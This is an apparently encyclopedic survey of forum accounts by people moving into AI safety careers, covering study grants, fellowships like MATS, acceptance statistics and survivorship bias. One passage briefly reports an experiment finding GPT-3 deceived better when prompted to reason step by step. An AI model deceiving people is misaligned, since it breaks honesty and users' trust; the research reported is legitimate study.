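# Career-changers' accounts of getting a first AI safety job, on LessWrong and the EA Forum

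## What the accounts are and who writes them

AI safety is the field of research, policy and supporting work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It has few settled career paths, and many people who want to work in it come from other occupations, often software engineering. A transition account is a first-person post in which one of them describes moving into the field or trying to.

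Authors post these accounts mainly on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism (EA) movement. People in EA try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them count AI among the gravest risks to humanity. The two forums share some readers, and some authors post the same text on both. The replies are also worth reading, because other applicants add their own figures and employers occasionally answer.

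People wanted such accounts before many existed. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (Bye, 2019) summarises a conversation with Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford who also coached people for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. So many software engineers had asked Carey how to quit their jobs and apply for safety engineering work that he had a usual answer.

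### A job search in 2019

The forerunner of these accounts, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, covered a wider job market than AI safety. An applicant with a medical background posted it on the EA Forum under a pseudonym in February 2019, after applying for 20 positions in twelve months and receiving no offer. The positions were in longtermism (work meant to improve the far future), in building the EA movement, or in supporting tasks such as grant-making. Only a few touched on AI, including project manager at the governance group GovAI and chief operating officer at Ought, an AI research organisation. The post is therefore weak evidence about AI safety hiring and no evidence about hiring for research engineering.

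At the end, the author listed every position with the stage reached and the hours spent. Applying for a job in the office of the philosopher Will MacAskill took 32 hours, including a two-day trial. The application to FHI's research scholars programme took 50 hours and ended after the second work test, a sample task that an employer sets applicants, sometimes for pay. Five applications reached what the author took to be the last round, and the author dropped three others. Four of the 20 application processes paid anything. The listed hours add up to just under 300, which fits the author's estimate of seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The author guessed that counting the time spent searching for openings and looking into visas would have doubled the total.

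To address the objection that one applicant proves little, the author mentioned several acquaintances with excellent degrees and strong motivation who had each applied for at least five EA positions and failed every time. Because the list included only people who had failed every time, it shows that such people existed but not how common they were. A reader then posted a log from 2018 recording at least 220 hours spent on changing career, about 101 of them on particular applications. That reader got a place on the same FHI programme after 30 hours' work on the application.

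Other writers were still linking to the 2019 post in May 2026. One early link came from *More writeups!*, a February 2020 LessWrong post by the user jefftk. A month later, rmoehn (2020) cited jefftk in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, which reported the result of a four-year attempt to become a researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The attempt had ended when its funding ended. rmoehn called this kind of writing an "I did X" post, one that includes what the author did wrong.

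By 2025 the EA Forum was asking for career posts. *Career Conversations Week (2025)* lists several dozen contributions for a themed week that July. The organisers intended the week for sharing knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. In October, *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice & Job Search* gave "community experiences" their own category. Its compiler, who was job-hunting at the time, had needed more than a year of reading to see where people giving advice on the forum disagreed.

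### What an account contains

Most writers begin with their old job and what unsettled them while they were in it. Marais was a freelance web designer who watched a video about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress (*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, 2026). Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant whose son kept bringing up AI on bicycle rides (*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, 2025). The former software developer who wrote *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) was unsettled by the release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

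A timeline follows, sometimes month by month, usually with counts of hours or actions. Chapman had spent about 740 hours on the career change by the end of 2024. Artyom K (2025), in *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, counted 453 hours on a single project and regretted many of them. Moneer (2025), in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition*, logged more than 170 actions over a year. These numbers are less exact than they look because each author decides what to count, and the same author's counts may differ between posts. Chapman reported 21 job applications for 2024 in his first post and 24 in his later update.

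Writers then explain their result, which is a different kind of statement from the timeline. Philippon (2025), in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, separated the two better than most. She told the story first, then listed the factors she thought had got her the job under a heading that calls them her theory, and warned that her case might not generalise. In Moneer's post, the explanation differs widely from the timeline. Job applications and work tests made up about 40 per cent of the logged effort, yet only one of the fifteen "ways" concerns applying for jobs. The rest are talks, meet-ups, free consulting and the like. A reader who copied the list would be copying the smaller part of the year, and the part that is easier to tell as a story, though Moneer had promised the unconventional part and said plainly that the list was not a roadmap.

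The accounts end with advice and often an offer to talk. Artyom K's advice, addressed to a past self, includes starting with projects of one or two months rather than six or more, and having senior researchers or the community approve them first.

### Why people write them

The most common reason authors give for writing is that they want to help whoever comes next. Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, wrote in 2022 about studying on a grant, and strangers were still contacting him about it a year later. He took this as a sign that people would use a sequel, so he posted *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* around the turn of 2024. Philippon wrote because an acquaintance urged her to, and she hoped to give newcomers a clearer idea of how to enter the field. Chapman called his post a way of giving back. To make himself finish it, he promised himself that he could then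 donate $1,000 to each of the non-profits that had helped him.

The developer who wrote the *postmortem* asked the forum to work out what went wrong in a failed career change, as software teams do after a system failure.

Some people also write to become more visible. Abdul Aal, a career-changer who joined both forums in 2026, did not want a résumé to be the only thing he brought to the community. Moneer wrote an earlier post partly to show commitment to the field. Marais said advisers had repeatedly told her to write in public, but she doubted that this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who replied that he was trying to hire people like her, agreed. He thought it was better to show success at the work one wants to do for a living, which usually is not writing.

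Someone who is still looking for work and expects employers to read the post has a reason to sound capable and to soften any criticism of the organisations involved. The 2019 applicant used a pseudonym so that future employers outside EA would not find the post, and removed a linked CV after the post spread further than expected.

### Jobs, routes and authors

Four kinds of job come up most often. A research engineer builds the software and runs the experiments that research depends on. A researcher chooses the questions and interprets the results, though in practice these two jobs overlap. Policy staff study how governments and companies should manage AI and try to inform their decisions. Operations staff handle events, budgets, offices and hiring. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* covers other jobs through interviews with a head of communications,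 a research manager and a head of finance.

Writers on the forums call many of these people "generalists", which can mislead outsiders. As Marais explains it, a generalist is a specialist in something other than research or policy, such as design or operations. Employers often want generalists to have "context" too, meaning knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and people.

The simplest route is upskilling, which on the forums means studying the skills needed in the new field, full-time or part-time. Some people study alone and live on savings, and others apply for a grant from a funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has paid individuals to study or do independent research. ARENA is a programme of about five weeks that teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety, and its curriculum is free online. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme in which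 newcomers carry out a project under a mentor. MATS, called SERI MATS in its early years, is a research fellowship that, by its own description, placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort in 2026.

Other routes are volunteering for an organisation and applying directly for a job. The head of finance interviewed by 80,000 Hours got his job at Goodfire, an AI interpretability start-up, through the general-interest form on its website. Few authors used only one route. Bailey went from a grant to MATS and then to a government job, while Philippon volunteered and sent out applications at the same time.

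The table gives each author's situation at the time of posting, which in several cases has probably changed since.

| Author | Earlier job | Year of posting | Situation when posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| rmoehn | Research student, then part-time work | 2020 | Leaving the field after four years |
| Bailey | Software engineer | 2023–24 | About to join the UK government's AI task force |
| Philippon | Software engineer | 2025 | Between jobs after a year of organising AI policy events |
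| Chapman | Urban planning consultant | 2025 | Still searching in March; operations director at MATS by the update |
| Artyom K | Software developer | 2025 | Independent researcher |
| Moneer | School principal, then consultant | 2025 | Career adviser for people moving into AI safety |
| Marais | Freelance web designer and developer | 2026 | Searching, with two volunteer projects nearly complete |
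| *Postmortem* author | Software developer, then policy student | 2026 | Giving up after a search without a single interview |

Software is the most common background, but some people moving in 2025 and 2026 have had long careers elsewhere. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields ranging from law to communications. They described the move to AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

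### Survivorship bias

That table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the writers chose to share their accounts, and people for whom things went well have more reason to write. Estimating a rate from it would risk survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from those who succeeded because those who failed are not in the sample.

When only successful people write accounts, a common step can look effective even if it makes no difference. Suppose that 1,000 people try to enter the field, 900 of them volunteer first, and 5 per cent find a job whether or not they volunteered. Of the 50 who succeed, 45 will have volunteered, so a reader will find volunteering in nine accounts out of ten and may conclude that it works. Accounts from the 855 people who volunteered but didn't find a job would correct that impression, but they were never written. Interviews have the same weakness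 when the interviewer picks people by outcome, as 80,000 Hours did for its three interviews about "successful" career pivots.

Bailey discussed the problem with a commenter under his second post, which is mostly, by his own description, about floundering and making mistakes. The commenter thanked him for covering the bad parts and argued that without such accounts, readers see the good papers but not the failed experiments. Bailey agreed and said this was his main reason for writing the post. He wanted struggling readers to be able to think that "things aren't yet worse than they were for Jay". He added that impressive research spreads more widely than ordinary research, so newcomers who judge the field by the research they see will overrate the typical researcher and underrate themselves. He thought someone below average does better to aim first for the middle, then for good, and only then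 for the top, than to aim for impressive work immediately.

Bailey did not mean that people should persist forever. In the same reply, he said he had decided to leave the field if he could not get a job in it and also failed twice to get funding. Both conditions had to hold, so rejections from employers would not have been enough while a grantmaker was still willing to fund him. The rule depends on other people's decisions, which makes it easy to apply on a bad day, but it doesn't specify how long he should apply for jobs before deciding that he could not get one.

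Bailey's candour solves only part of the problem, because he wrote his post with a job offer in hand. Readers can learn from his failures that mistakes are survivable, but not how many people made the same mistakes and never got in. That would require accounts from people who left, and even they are a selected group, since someone who drifts away after three rejections is unlikely to come back and write a long post about it.

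Some authors have begun to say this about themselves. After a reader asked Moneer whether there was a more direct path than 170 actions, Moneer added a warning to the post about survivorship bias, hindsight bias (which makes a chaotic year look planned) and self-serving bias (which leads people to credit strategy for results that came from luck or money). The *postmortem* goes further and tells readers not to base a decision on it, but to find a good survey of people who had attempted the switch.

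The organisations that run fellowships and courses are well placed to follow up the applicants they rejected, because they have their names and application scores. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 of these organisations and found that none had published such a follow-up.

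## Self-study and grants before the first job

A software engineer who wants to do technical AI safety work usually has to learn machine learning first, and needs money to live on while studying. Jay Bailey's first account, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, covers both problems in detail and links to his full LTFF application, including the amounts of money.

### Jay Bailey's grant

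Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including eighteen months at Amazon. He had never had a machine-learning job and was halfway through fast.ai, an online course. His computer science degree had included little mathematics.

The LTFF advised applicants to spend one or two hours on the application. Bailey spent longer than that polishing his study plan, then took days to decide how much money to ask for. He named three figures: 50, 75 and 100 per cent of his pay as a contractor. He told the fund that he did not expect the full amount and might turn down the grant at half pay. It gave him 75 per cent, plus a budget for tutors and computing.

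He had no other grants to compare with, but his figure was close to the fund's rule of thumb. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the LTFF, explained in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they often offered new grantees about 70 per cent of what they would earn in industry. They wanted to let people switch without a huge sacrifice and to deter anyone who was only after easy money.

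Bailey planned 25 hours of concentrated study a week and managed about 20, ranging from 15 in his worst weeks to 30 in his best. He completed a first course in linear algebra, some probability and, in his words "poorly", some calculus. He reproduced several algorithms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and worked through about three quarters of the curriculum of MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp. He also built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch. A few other items on his list, including his first original research, came from MATS, which he joined before the five months were over, so the list makes the grant look somewhat more productive than it was.

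His most useful step was getting early feedback on his plan. AI Safety Support, a non-profit that helped newcomers, worked on it with him, and he then showed it to people at the labs where he hoped to work. They persuaded him to skip much of the preparation. He had believed he needed a full course in linear algebra before using PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks, but that turned out to be "very far from true", so he learned the mathematics alongside the engineering. The algebra did help later, when he got to transformers.

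He also recommends paying for tutors. He had tutors for mathematics, the ideas behind reinforcement learning and the bootcamp exercises. He argues that when a grant is already replacing a professional's salary, a few hours of tutoring add little to the cost and speed up everything else the grant funds.

The plan also set aside time for a subfield he had not yet chosen. After two months he had meant to go deeper into reinforcement learning, but he saw that the field was moving towards language models and used the time to study transformers instead. He thinks he probably would not have got into MATS otherwise, which is a reasonable guess, since he went on to do language-model research there.

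### Two slower attempts

Artyom K, the developer with the 453-hour project, started in the same year with a similar timetable, planning to go from senior software developer to research engineer at an AI lab in about six months. Three years later Artyom K, by then an independent researcher, listed that plan as the first mistake.

Some of Artyom K's problems were unrelated to planning. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Artyom K emigrated that summer while trying to study. A grant and a bootcamp stipend helped but did not provide a stable income. Artyom K also read English research too slowly, and came to think that a newcomer needs to read 200 to 300 words a minute to keep up with the literature.

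Artyom K spent too much of the first year on theory, reading an introductory AI safety course and taking notes despite being better suited to running experiments. Artyom K now advises splitting time 60/40 between theory and practice rather than 90/10. Artyom K later won a bounty from the UK's AI Security Institute with about three weeks' work, and rated that result above taking part in MATS or ARENA, which had taken far more time. One prize is weak evidence for preferring quick projects to long programmes, but it is consistent with the complaint about too much theory.

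Artyom K makes the six-month plan sound more foolish than it looks beside Bailey's record. Bailey also planned six months of study. At the end of it he had a place at MATS, and he got a job about a year and a half after his grant began. The two plans differed mainly in what each man expected to have when the money ran out.

rmoehn, who left the field in 2020, drew what sounds like the opposite lesson. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and had tried from the start to produce research and get hired. He wrote one program to persuade an organisation to hire him. When another organisation, Ought, turned him down, he improved its software anyway. Each application took him up to a week, and he felt this badly disrupted his research. Two weeks after the original post he added that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, which he was by then studying for the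 third time.

Artyom K regretted spending too much time on theory, meaning reading about AI safety, while rmoehn regretted doing too little groundwork in mathematics, machine learning and research practice. Despite these different regrets, they lacked much the same preparation. Neither had spent the first year as Bailey did, building standard machine-learning systems and learning the mathematics as it came up.

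rmoehn kept revising his diagnosis, however. By December 2020 he thought that early projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, and that he might have done better in programming-language theory, which already interested him, than in machine learning. When Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing struggling newcomers, asked what would have changed the outcome, rmoehn described a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call. He lived in southern Japan, far from any research hub, and still did not know how to find such a person. Money mattered as well. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had paid for nine months of his work, and then the LTFF and another fund both rejected him.

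### An ordinary machine-learning job first

One reader of rmoehn's post questioned the choice of employers more than the choice of studies, arguing that trying to get hired early was not a big mistake but trying to get hired only by alignment organisations was very limiting. The commenter thought most people could work as a machine-learning engineer elsewhere for one or two years before joining a safety team, instead of joining one straight from university, with little difference to their eventual impact. The commenter added that this depends on how much a person already knows, how quickly they learn and how much supervision they need, and that the engineering route might not suit someone who only wants to do theory.

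rmoehn agreed and could not remember why he had dismissed the idea. He would still have needed to talk to a working engineer, he added, to find out what such jobs require. After leaving the field he had considered polishing his machine-learning skills for three months and then applying for ordinary jobs, which was the commenter's plan "only four years late". The pandemic had begun, though, and he did not want to risk his income, so he took a software job as soon as he could.

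Another commenter had a similar experience over a longer period. They gave up on alignment in about 2005, became a software engineer in 2011, and found that being good at a job brought money and confidence. In 2017 they returned to alignment research as an unpaid sideline, and they urged rmoehn to stay in touch with the field for the same reason.

The case for an ordinary job is strongest for people who, like rmoehn, need both income and supervision, because a study grant provides only the income. It is weaker for anyone who expects the important decisions about AI to come within a few years, since they would spend one or two of those years on other work. Bailey said he was happy to spend a couple of years building skills because he did not expect advanced AI very soon.

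Not every machine-learning job teaches the skills that safety research uses. One iOS engineer moved to image-classification work, lost the job a year later, and then attended ARBOx, a short course in Oxford on machine learning for AI safety. Participants programmed in pairs, and the engineer was often the weaker partner because of gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch and linear algebra.

### Self-study in 2026

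That engineer went on to study ARENA's free curriculum alone. This is a common choice, and a commenter on *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice* called the curriculum part of the standard advice for anyone who wants to do technical research. In ARENA's classes, pairs of students often finish a notebook of exercises in a day. The engineer went more slowly, making flashcards, watching videos to picture the harder ideas and doing extra reading. The engineer's most useful discovery after two months was that they liked building tools for researchers but had little interest in reading and writing papers.

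In 2026 an engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a longer set of recommendations. The engineer had taught material from BlueDot, a training organisation, at a university, and BlueDot later hired them. They estimate that studying and job-hunting together take about a year, so they advise newcomers to make sure they can afford it. They suggest first deciding which problems matter, then learning Python and PyTorch, building a small language model by following a free video lesson, and using ARENA to go deeper. After that, they think the best exercise is to pick an interesting paper, reproduce its results and see what goes wrong.

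The same author advises against studying alone, because other people keep a learner motivated and may become collaborators. Researchers are often willing to talk over lunch in a shared office, and the author suggests that visitors bring something they are working on so they have specific questions to ask.

This author considers a degree a worse option than a fellowship, because it takes a long time and includes lectures on things that don't matter, while a fellowship aims directly at AI safety work. The author still thinks a degree is much better than nothing, partly because some employers care about credentials and partly because a student loan can support someone who is working through ARENA alongside their studies.

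Newcomers might also wonder how much programming to learn when language models write so much of the code. The Christchurch author accepts that people use models for this all the time, but points out that programmes such as ARENA and MATS often set coding interviews that applicants must pass without one. The author recommends practising puzzle-style interview questions, but only once an application requires it. The iOS engineer prepared for a week for each of two fellowships' timed tests and still did worse than expected, being new to Python and slow under pressure, but found mock tests written by a language model excellent preparation. Both accounts are about passing tests, and neither settles how much unaided programming the job itself now demands.

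### Grants open in late 2026

Nobody can now repeat Bailey's application, because the LTFF has closed. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it funded 37.4 per cent of all applications, or half of those that passed a quick first screening, according to Bergal and colleagues. Those figures cover every kind of project, so they don't show how often requests for study money succeeded. At the end of 2022, soon after Bailey applied, the managers raised their standard because available funding had fallen. Under the new standard, they would have refused 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year.

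A reader of the April 2023 report asked how many people with study grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had published no figures, but a manager replied that informal internal checks suggested the grants often helped people progress faster, and that the fund hoped to publish a proper evaluation.

The managers announced the closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they wanted to do other work and that other funders had set up large programmes, including career-change grants. Individuals can still apply to several of these.

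| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Awards to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | 1,362 grants, $4.3 million |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | 84 grants, $5.3 million |
| Coefficient Giving career development and transition funding | No published range | Usually within 6 weeks | No published total |
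| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | No published target | First report due by the end of 2026 |

None of the four publishes an acceptance rate. The average career transition grant is about $63,000. The average rapid grant is a little over $3,000, which would cover a short project or a few weeks of study.

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* are the closest match to what Bailey had, but they have stricter requirements. Applicants must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and show concrete recent action, such as research, writing or strong work in another field. Bailey had completed half an online course, so he might have found that last requirement hard to meet. On an earlier version of its page, BlueDot asked for a plan built around talking to people, trying short projects and applying for roles, not "six months alone with a laptop." Someone who mainly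 wants time to explore can try BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, which cover living costs. The application takes about 15 minutes, but people already active in the community have better odds. BlueDot cannot send money to some countries, including China, India and Russia.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* accepts applicants from any country and covers independent study. One of its examples is a physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine-learning curriculum. It also pays for degrees, which BlueDot generally does not. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, used a grant for a master's in machine learning at University College London and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. The funder chose her as a success story, so her case shows only that this slower route can work. Another recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that he would have made the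 move several months later without his grant.

The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, is a less obvious place to ask for study money. It lists researcher training as something it supports, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, and too few new organisations to employ them. Most of the LTFF's remaining money is going through *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. The platform is open to individuals, and its first round is planned to give away about $20 million, with further rounds roughly every three months.

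## Fellowships, from application to what came after

Unlike a study grant, a fellowship offers a mentor and usually an office full of people doing similar work. MATS pays $1,600 a week for twelve weeks and covers travel, housing and weekday meals, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Few applicants are accepted, and most who have full-time jobs would have to leave them or negotiate time off, because MATS normally expects 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London.

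### Admission

MATS reports an acceptance rate of about 4 to 7 per cent on its website but gives no breakdown. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, does give one. It is dated 10 May 2026 and hosted on a separate website. Several of its written summaries do not match its tables, so the tables are the better guide.

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991, and then graded those who remained against a rubric. The 804 who got through chose which mentors to apply to. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list. It made offers to 5.7 per cent of all applicants, or about 16 per cent of those who reached the mentors' stage.

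The rubric for the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, put career-changers at a disadvantage. Research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Software engineering was 30 per cent of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total. If an applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' topics, the research score was cut by 40 per cent. A good software engineer with no research record therefore had few ways to earn points. Applicants with references from AI safety organisations also did better than those with other kinds of reference, and an outsider is unlikely to have one.

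Other programmes publish less. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says it typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme without a stipend, is easier to enter. One successful applicant put the acceptance rate for its autumn 2025 cohort at around 18 per cent. A MATS staff member gave the older MATS figures below in a LessWrong discussion.

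| Programme | Round | Acceptance rate | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | 33% | Not stated |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applications |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | About 7% | Applicants who completed every stage |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% | First-stage applications |
| Pivotal | Typical round | Around 3% | Not stated |
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | Around 18% | Not stated |

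MATS became far more selective after 2022, but not between 2025 and 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 applications for summer 2026, but the 2026 count seems to include everyone who submitted the first form. Working back from the two percentages for 2025 gives roughly 2,400 people who started an application that year, slightly more than in 2026.

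### What a rejection tells the applicant

A rejection is weaker evidence about someone's ability than it feels. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines how well the information in fellows' applications predicted their mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. The summary gives the share of variation in ratings explained by the applications as under 25 per cent, but the table gives 8, 34 and 26 per cent. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, and a statistical model fitted to so few people partly fits noise, so the real share could well be lower.

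MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on the coding test 70 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort. Among those who got in, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The applicant who reported SPAR's rate scored 600 out of 600 but got no offer from MATS, and knew people who had got in with 480 or 500.

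None of this means selection is random. Mentors can only rate the people MATS admits, and a trait that separates applicants sharply may predict little within a group already chosen for it. Height, for example, has a lot to do with who joins a professional basketball team but hardly predicts who will be its best player. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the same problem. It found a correlation of only 0.05 between the rubric score and results on a five-hour engineering test set by Anthropic and OpenAI, but all 87 people who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection. The rubric does seem to identify weak applications, since mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants who reached them. A near miss at the mentors' stage is therefore much weaker evidence about an applicant than a low score early on.

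MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-timers in summer 2026. About 49 per cent of returning applicants reached the mentors, against 31 per cent of first-timers. Of those, mentors ranked 25.9 per cent of the returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of the first-timers. The mentors' stage therefore widened the gap at least as much as the earlier stages did, although the analyst attributed most of the gap to the earlier stages.

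That doesn't prove that reapplying helps, because people who came close last time, or who have since published something, are probably more likely to try again. The form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not how far they got.

### Applying to several programmes

If someone applied to five programmes, each with MATS's 5.7 per cent acceptance rate, and the decisions were independent, they would have about a 25 per cent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.943⁵). They would need to apply to twelve for a better than even chance.

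Real decisions are not independent, because the same person applies each time with the same CV and references. Some programmes even share materials. Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, accepts the coding score and references an applicant has already submitted to MATS. The 5.7 per cent is also an average over very different people. If a tenth of applicants each had a 40 per cent chance at any programme and everyone else had just under 2 per cent, the average would still be 5.7 per cent. After five applications, the strong tenth would have a 92 per cent chance of an offer and the others about 9 per cent.

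Those numbers are invented, but offers seem to cluster. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors and acceptances from five in a single round, after which the applicant took a different opportunity. The applicant with the perfect coding score, who was a student and not a career-changer, applied to seven programmes and got offers from three.

That student also logged the hours spent applying. The MATS application took 22 hours: four on the general form, thirteen on questions for particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. All seven applications took about 60. The application to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, took three and a half hours and led to an offer, so the time spent had little to do with the outcome in this case. The student still recommended writing the MATS form carefully, because most of the answers could be reused elsewhere.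 Pivotal has since cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

### Jay Bailey at MATS and after

Bailey got into MATS while he was on his study grant, and *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is mostly about what went wrong after that. His goal had been to "get into SERIMATS", but he now thinks it should have been to do good research in a particular subfield, with MATS as one possible step. Without a subfield in mind, he applied to any mentor who seemed likely to take him and whose work was somewhat relevant.

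Two mentors accepted Bailey. Beth Barnes worked on evaluations, which test whether AI models can do dangerous things, and Owain Evans worked on the alignment of language models. Bailey chose Evans because he doubted that governments or AI companies would pay attention to an alarming test result. He didn't know that Barnes's team was already evaluating GPT-4 before its release. He thinks that if he had talked to both mentors before choosing, he might have found out that at least one company took such tests seriously.

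At MATS he was surrounded by people who wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and he spent a lot of time on mathematics to keep up. He later considered this a mistake, because as a software engineer he was never going to match colleagues who had pure mathematics degrees and had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad.

Evans's projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when prompted to reason step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within two days. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared it would help others build more capable models. Bailey disagreed about the danger but went along with the request, and afterwards he took less initiative. He blames himself for that, since the experiment could just as easily have failed.

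Bailey went home to Australia intending to move into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. He applied to MATS again, to a single mentor, and was paired with a younger partner for a two-week research sprint. The partner had brought the idea and, because of the time difference, was always a day ahead. After a week the partner proposed that they finish separately. Bailey struggled alone for a couple of days and gave up. The partner got in, and Bailey came to see the split as lucky, because if the partner's efforts had got them both in, he would have spent two more months on work that didn't suit him.

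By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with another researcher, Joseph Bloom. The project started badly because Bloom moved to Britain instead of working with him in Australia, the software was hard to set up, and Bailey put in too few hours. Bailey first took this for laziness, but later realised that he hadn't known how to begin and had been too embarrassed to ask.

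The project recovered when Bailey took on a list of engineering jobs that Bloom wanted done but kept putting off, and left the analysis to Bloom. Bailey used made-up numbers to explain why this helped even though Bloom was better at both. In his example, Bloom was five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering would then save Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom could do as much research as Bailey could in two and a half hours.

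Meanwhile, the case against working on evaluations no longer held. GPT-4 had come out two weeks after Bailey gave up on the subject, AI companies had promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the British government had committed £100 million to an AI task force. He applied for evaluation jobs. Apollo Research turned him down late in its hiring process, but the task force hired him.

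It is hard to say how much MATS contributed to that. He met Bloom in an office that MATS had encouraged its fellows to visit, and the experience with language models that he relied on when applying for jobs came partly from MATS. But his engineering experience came from his old career, and the demand for evaluators came from events outside his control. He advises people to join such a programme because they know what they want from it, not because it seems generally useful. He may be too hard on his younger self, since he learned which subfield suited him partly by trying two.

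### Whether fellowships cause careers

MATS advertises that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Measuring the fellowship's contribution would also require knowing how many of them would have done so without it. The evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes found no follow-up of rejected applicants, and found that only two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The specialist also noted that 30 per cent of alumni in MATS's own report said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field.

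As a remedy, the auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants who scored 71 and 69 are probably about equally able. If 60 per cent of those who scored 71 work in AI safety eighteen months later, and 40 per cent of those who scored 69 do, the 20-point gap is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on borderline applicants. Much of the outcome data is on LinkedIn, but the auditor noted that using old applications this way needs fresh consent or a documented legal basis.

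MATS would be hard to study like this. Its mentors make their own rankings, so no single score decides who gets an offer. The rubric does have a numerical cutoff, but mentors rarely ranked anyone just above it, so those applicants were almost as unlikely to get a place as the ones just below. The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would make a better comparison with the 126 who got offers, if few of the 63 later got in. Even then, the groups are small. If around 60 per cent of each eventually worked in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points either way. The auditor expected this problem and suggested pooling data from several programmes.

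In reply, a MATS leader said MATS's main goal was to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, not to create careers that would never have happened otherwise. In an earlier survey, 78 per cent of respondents had said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The leader argued hardest against another commenter's suggestion to admit one round of strong applicants by lottery. The leader's reasons were that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing whom they work with, and that MATS believes it has too few years left before very powerful AI to use a cohort for an experiment.

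Those are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to the auditor's plan, which uses decisions MATS has already made, as the auditor pointed out. The emphasis on speed also makes a study easier, because researchers can measure the time from application to first job for both accepted and rejected applicants.

A better objection came from someone who works on a different programme, ML4Good. They expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a study of borderline cases would miss those three. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. If so, the study would be more useful to an applicant near the cutoff deciding what a place is worth than to a funder deciding whether the programme should exist.

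### Where fellows go

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the largest public count of what fellows do next, covering 647 profiles from nine fellowships. Of these people, 80 (12.4 per cent) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards. The rate afterwards was 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA. The true rates of doing a later fellowship are probably higher, because the profiles included people still on their fellowships.

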